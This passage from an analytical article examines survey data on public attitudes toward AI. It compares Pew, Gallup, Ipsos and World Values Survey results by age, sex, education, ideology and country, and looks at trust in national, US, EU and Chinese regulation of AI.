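In most of the countries surveyed, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew shows a significant gap in 19 countries in its chart but reports 18 in its text. The gap is widest in Greece, where 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned. The median gap in the chart is 17 points.

Concern rises with age in every high-income country except South Korea, but in only four of the nine middle-income ones (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa). Differences in awareness don't explain this pattern well. South Korea has a 46-point age gap in awareness but no significant age gap in concern, while Brazil's age gap is larger for concern (28 points) than for awareness (21 points).

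In ten of the countries with an age gap in concern, older people were less likely to answer, so the gap among people who answered is slightly wider than the chart shows. For excitement, the gap among people who answered is narrower. In Israel, 46% of the younger group and 15% of the older group were mainly excited. If 30% of older Israelis had given no answer, about 21% of those who answered would be mainly excited, still less than half the share of the younger group.

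In some countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. In the United Kingdom, for example, 47% of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men. People with less education were more concerned in about half of the countries, but Pew gives no percentages for this group.

In many countries, concern was also less common among near-constant internet users. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who were online less often. That is close to the 18% among Greeks under 35, though the two groups overlap.

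### Awareness and excitement

In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of this group were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Overall, 22% of South Korean adults were mainly excited, and these two groups account for about 19 of those 22 percentage points. The remaining 3 points come from the 21% of adults who had heard nothing about AI, which implies that roughly 14% of them were mainly excited.

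Countries with higher awareness of AI are not more excited about it. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between high awareness and excitement is −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between high awareness and concern is 0.36, or 0.23 when nonresponse is excluded, but neither figure is statistically significant with so few countries.

Comparing the two income groups gives much the same result. Pew does not publish these medians, but they follow from its national figures.

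| Median share | 16 high-income countries | 9 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly excited | 15.5% | 16% |
| Mainly concerned | 36% | 31% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 41% |
| No answer | 2% | 10% |

Missing answers lower the reported share of people who are excited about AI in middle-income countries. Among people who answered, the median share who are excited is 19% in middle-income countries and 16% in high-income ones. The median share who are concerned is 34% in middle-income countries and 37.5% in high-income ones.

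Awareness goes with excitement among people but not among countries, partly because the expected difference between countries is small. Suppose that hearing a lot about AI made people everywhere 20 points more likely to be excited. The share of people who have heard a lot is 39 points higher in Germany than in Kenya, so the share who are excited should be about 8 points higher, but it is 17% in both countries. Other national differences, such as in job security or news coverage, could easily hide an 8-point difference.

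The link between awareness and enthusiasm among individuals may not be causal either, because being young or liking technology could lead to both. Gallup, an American polling company, had the same problem in its survey of AI use. Its researcher Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that frequent users trusted AI more and worried less, but that Gallup did not know whether using AI made people worry less or people who worried less used it more.

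According to The News International, Moira Fagan of Pew linked greater awareness of AI with a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs. This does not contradict the South Korean figures, because someone can expect job losses and still be excited about AI in medicine or at home.

### Trust to regulate AI

Most people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, though the national figures range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

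| 25-country median | Trust | Do not trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Poushter and colleagues publish results by ideology only for trust, so their results don't show whether the left or the right has heard more about AI or worries more about it.

In 15 of the 22 countries where Pew asked about ideology, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. The largest gap was in Australia, where 53% of the right and 15% of the left trusted the United States. Turkey was the only country with a significant gap in the other direction, where 16% of the right and 30% of the left did.

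Trust in the EU, by contrast, is often higher on the left. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. Supporters of right-wing populist parties were also less trusting. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view.

In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of governing parties were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, where Donald Trump, a Republican, was president, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. If party support matters more than views on regulation, this gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

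### Opinions of AI or of the regulator?

Many of these gaps probably reflect people's general views of the United States and the EU. In the Netherlands, for example, people on the right were 16 points more likely than those on the left to trust the United States on AI, but 24 points less likely to trust the EU. A belief about whether governments in general can control AI would push both figures in the same direction.

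People who view a country or the EU favorably are also much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Opinion of the United States was linked to trust in it on AI in every other country surveyed.

General opinion of the United States could explain a whole ideology gap only if the left and right differ enough in that opinion. Suppose that liking the United States raised trust by 45 points in Australia, as it does in Turkey, and that the Australian right was 50 points more likely than the left to like it. That would account for 22.5 points of the actual 38-point gap. The rest could come from how strongly people like or dislike the United States, which a split between favorable and unfavorable misses,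 or from opinions about AI itself.

Feelings about AI do seem to matter. In 19 countries, mainly excited people were more likely than mainly concerned people to trust their own country to regulate AI. In Greece, 51% of the excited did, compared with 16% of the concerned. Excited people were also more trusting of foreign regulators:

| Regulator | Country surveyed | Trust among mainly excited | Trust among mainly concerned |
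|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Greece | 62% | 30% |
| United States | Brazil | 58% | 30% |
| China | Mexico | 56% | 32% |

Unlike the left-right gaps, these are all in the same direction. They may mean that people worry less about AI when they think someone can control it, or that people who like AI see less need for strict control. Some people may also be more trusting in general. Pew could separate general trust from views about AI by also asking whether people trust the same governments to regulate something unrelated, such as medicines.

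In 19 countries, young adults were more likely than older adults to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of young adults did, compared with 21% of older adults. Young adults in most countries also have a better opinion of China generally. In 19 countries, people with more education were more likely than those with less to trust the EU. In the United Kingdom, 67% of those with more education did, compared with 49% of those with less.

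### Young Americans in 2026

In the United States, the link between youth and enthusiasm for AI was already weak in 2025 and has since weakened further. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in a June 2026 survey, 55% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of Americans overall. Nine percent of Americans were mainly excited.

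| Mainly concerned | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2024, adults under 30 were 17 points less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about AI, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely. The 2025 figure for the youngest group has a margin of error of about four points, and the 2026 margin is probably wider, so the exact size of the latest rise is uncertain. But concern among under-30s rose each year, by 16 points in total, which is too much to be due to chance.

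Young Americans are still somewhat more likely to be excited, at 11% compared with 4% of those 65 and over. Both shares have fallen since 2021, when they were 25% and 11%. Pew's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* reports that, in a February 2026 survey, younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm society and themselves over the next 20 years.

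Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In several countries outside the United States, including Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, adults under 35 were more worried than older ones about AI taking jobs, according to The News International. Young adults in Canada, France and Sweden had been less concerned than older adults about AI overall in 2025. Their worry about jobs doesn't show whether their overall concern has since caught up, as it has in the United States.

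Party differences in concern are also changing. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were mainly concerned. A year later the figures were 56% and 49%, according to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The new seven-point gap is probably real, since chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points between groups of this size. It is much smaller than the 18-point party gap in trust.

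### Pew's 2026 global survey

The News International reports that in the 2026 survey of 37 countries, a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 medians because the list of countries changed. Lippert and colleagues report that concern is growing only "in some places" and is especially widespread in high-income countries.

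The 2026 results on trust attracted attention because China ranked ahead of the US and EU. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, notes that the comparison covers 12 countries and regions, about a third of those in the survey. The News International gives medians for the seven middle-income countries among those 12. The 2025 column below is calculated from Pew's national figures.

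| Median trust to regulate AI | 9 middle-income countries, 2025 | 7 middle-income countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 35% |
| European Union | 42% | 34% |
| China | 39% | 43% |

The change in which countries were surveyed could account for the whole reversal, including the United States' apparent loss of 15 points in a year. The News International says people trusted China most in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Pew surveyed none of these places in 2025. China was also doing better in 2025 than the medians suggest, with higher trust than the United States in five of the nine countries, including Indonesia and South Africa.

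Some real change is still likely. Fagan said that opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and views of a country are closely related to trust in it to regulate AI.

### Why Gallup found more optimism

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a 2026 Gallup and Microsoft survey, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Gault names the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, excitement exceeded concern in only 2 of 25 countries.

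The contrast is partly due to differences between the two lists of countries. Diego-Rosell said he had not seen results for Germany or France, which are both in Pew's survey. But he named Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom among the countries with the most worry, and none of them is an exception, so positive feelings were presumably ahead there too. In Canada, Pew found five times as many people who were mainly concerned as mainly excited.

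The questions also differ. Pew asks about *increased* use of AI, which draws attention to change, while Gallup measures positive and negative emotions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that the same people often feel both excited and nervous, and Pew's question puts many of them in its middle category.

Could Pew's middle answer hide a positive majority? Let $e$ be the share mainly excited, $c$ the share mainly concerned and $m$ the share in the middle. If everyone in the middle had to choose a side and $x$ of them chose excitement, the excited would be ahead when

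$$e+x>c+(m-x)$$

For Canada, with $e=9$ and $c=m=45$, $x$ would have to exceed 40.5, which means more than nine in ten people in the middle would have to lean toward excitement. In the Netherlands, about seven in ten would be enough. The middle answer could therefore explain the Dutch contrast, but it is unlikely to explain the Canadian one unless the rest of the wording also contributed.

American pessimism about AI does not depend on the wording of Pew's question, though the balance of opinion in other countries may. Roser compared five American surveys that asked different questions, and all of them found more negative than positive opinions. A Quinnipiac University poll without the 37% who gave a middle answer in Pew's survey still found 55% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 34% expecting more good than harm.

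Gallup also asked about the expected effects of AI only among adults who were aware of it. In 25 countries, most of these adults expected AI to improve their daily lives. If people who have heard more about AI are more positive, as they are in many of the countries Pew surveyed, leaving out those unaware of it would raise Gallup's figures.

### Considering many traits together

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) considers many traits at once, unlike Pew's report. It uses data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, which asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The analysis covers 40,960 people in 24 countries, nine of which were also in Pew's 2025 survey. Among people who chose one or the other, 57% said good.

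Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict this answer from 287 other survey items. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The best predictor by far was whether people think science and technology make the world better. That belief was among the ten strongest predictors at least some of the time in all 24 countries, while year of birth was regularly among the top ten in only four countries.

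Age may still matter, because young people may like AI partly because they like technology more in general. The result also doesn't show that optimism about science causes optimism about AI, since the two questions are similar and one attitude could explain both answers. Removing the science question lowered the model's accuracy only from 77% to 75%, so other answers must contain much of the same information. For example, university education and email use also predicted a favorable view, consistent with Pew's results on education and internet use.

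Pew did not publish the ideology split, but Flanders and Nungsari's analysis offers some indirect evidence on it. They sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favorable view of AI ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in one group of secular individualists, but other religious groups were at about 60%. Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion. The groups do not form a left-right scale, but the result suggests that broad political values are a poor guide to opinions of AI.

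The factors that predict opinion in one country may also not predict it in another. When the model was trained on 23 countries and tested on the remaining one, its average accuracy fell to 65%, and in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was little better than guessing. As a group, those four countries had the most favorable opinions, at 66%, despite relatively low optimism about science. But that figure excludes many people in Egypt and Indonesia who gave no opinion, some of whom had never heard of AI.
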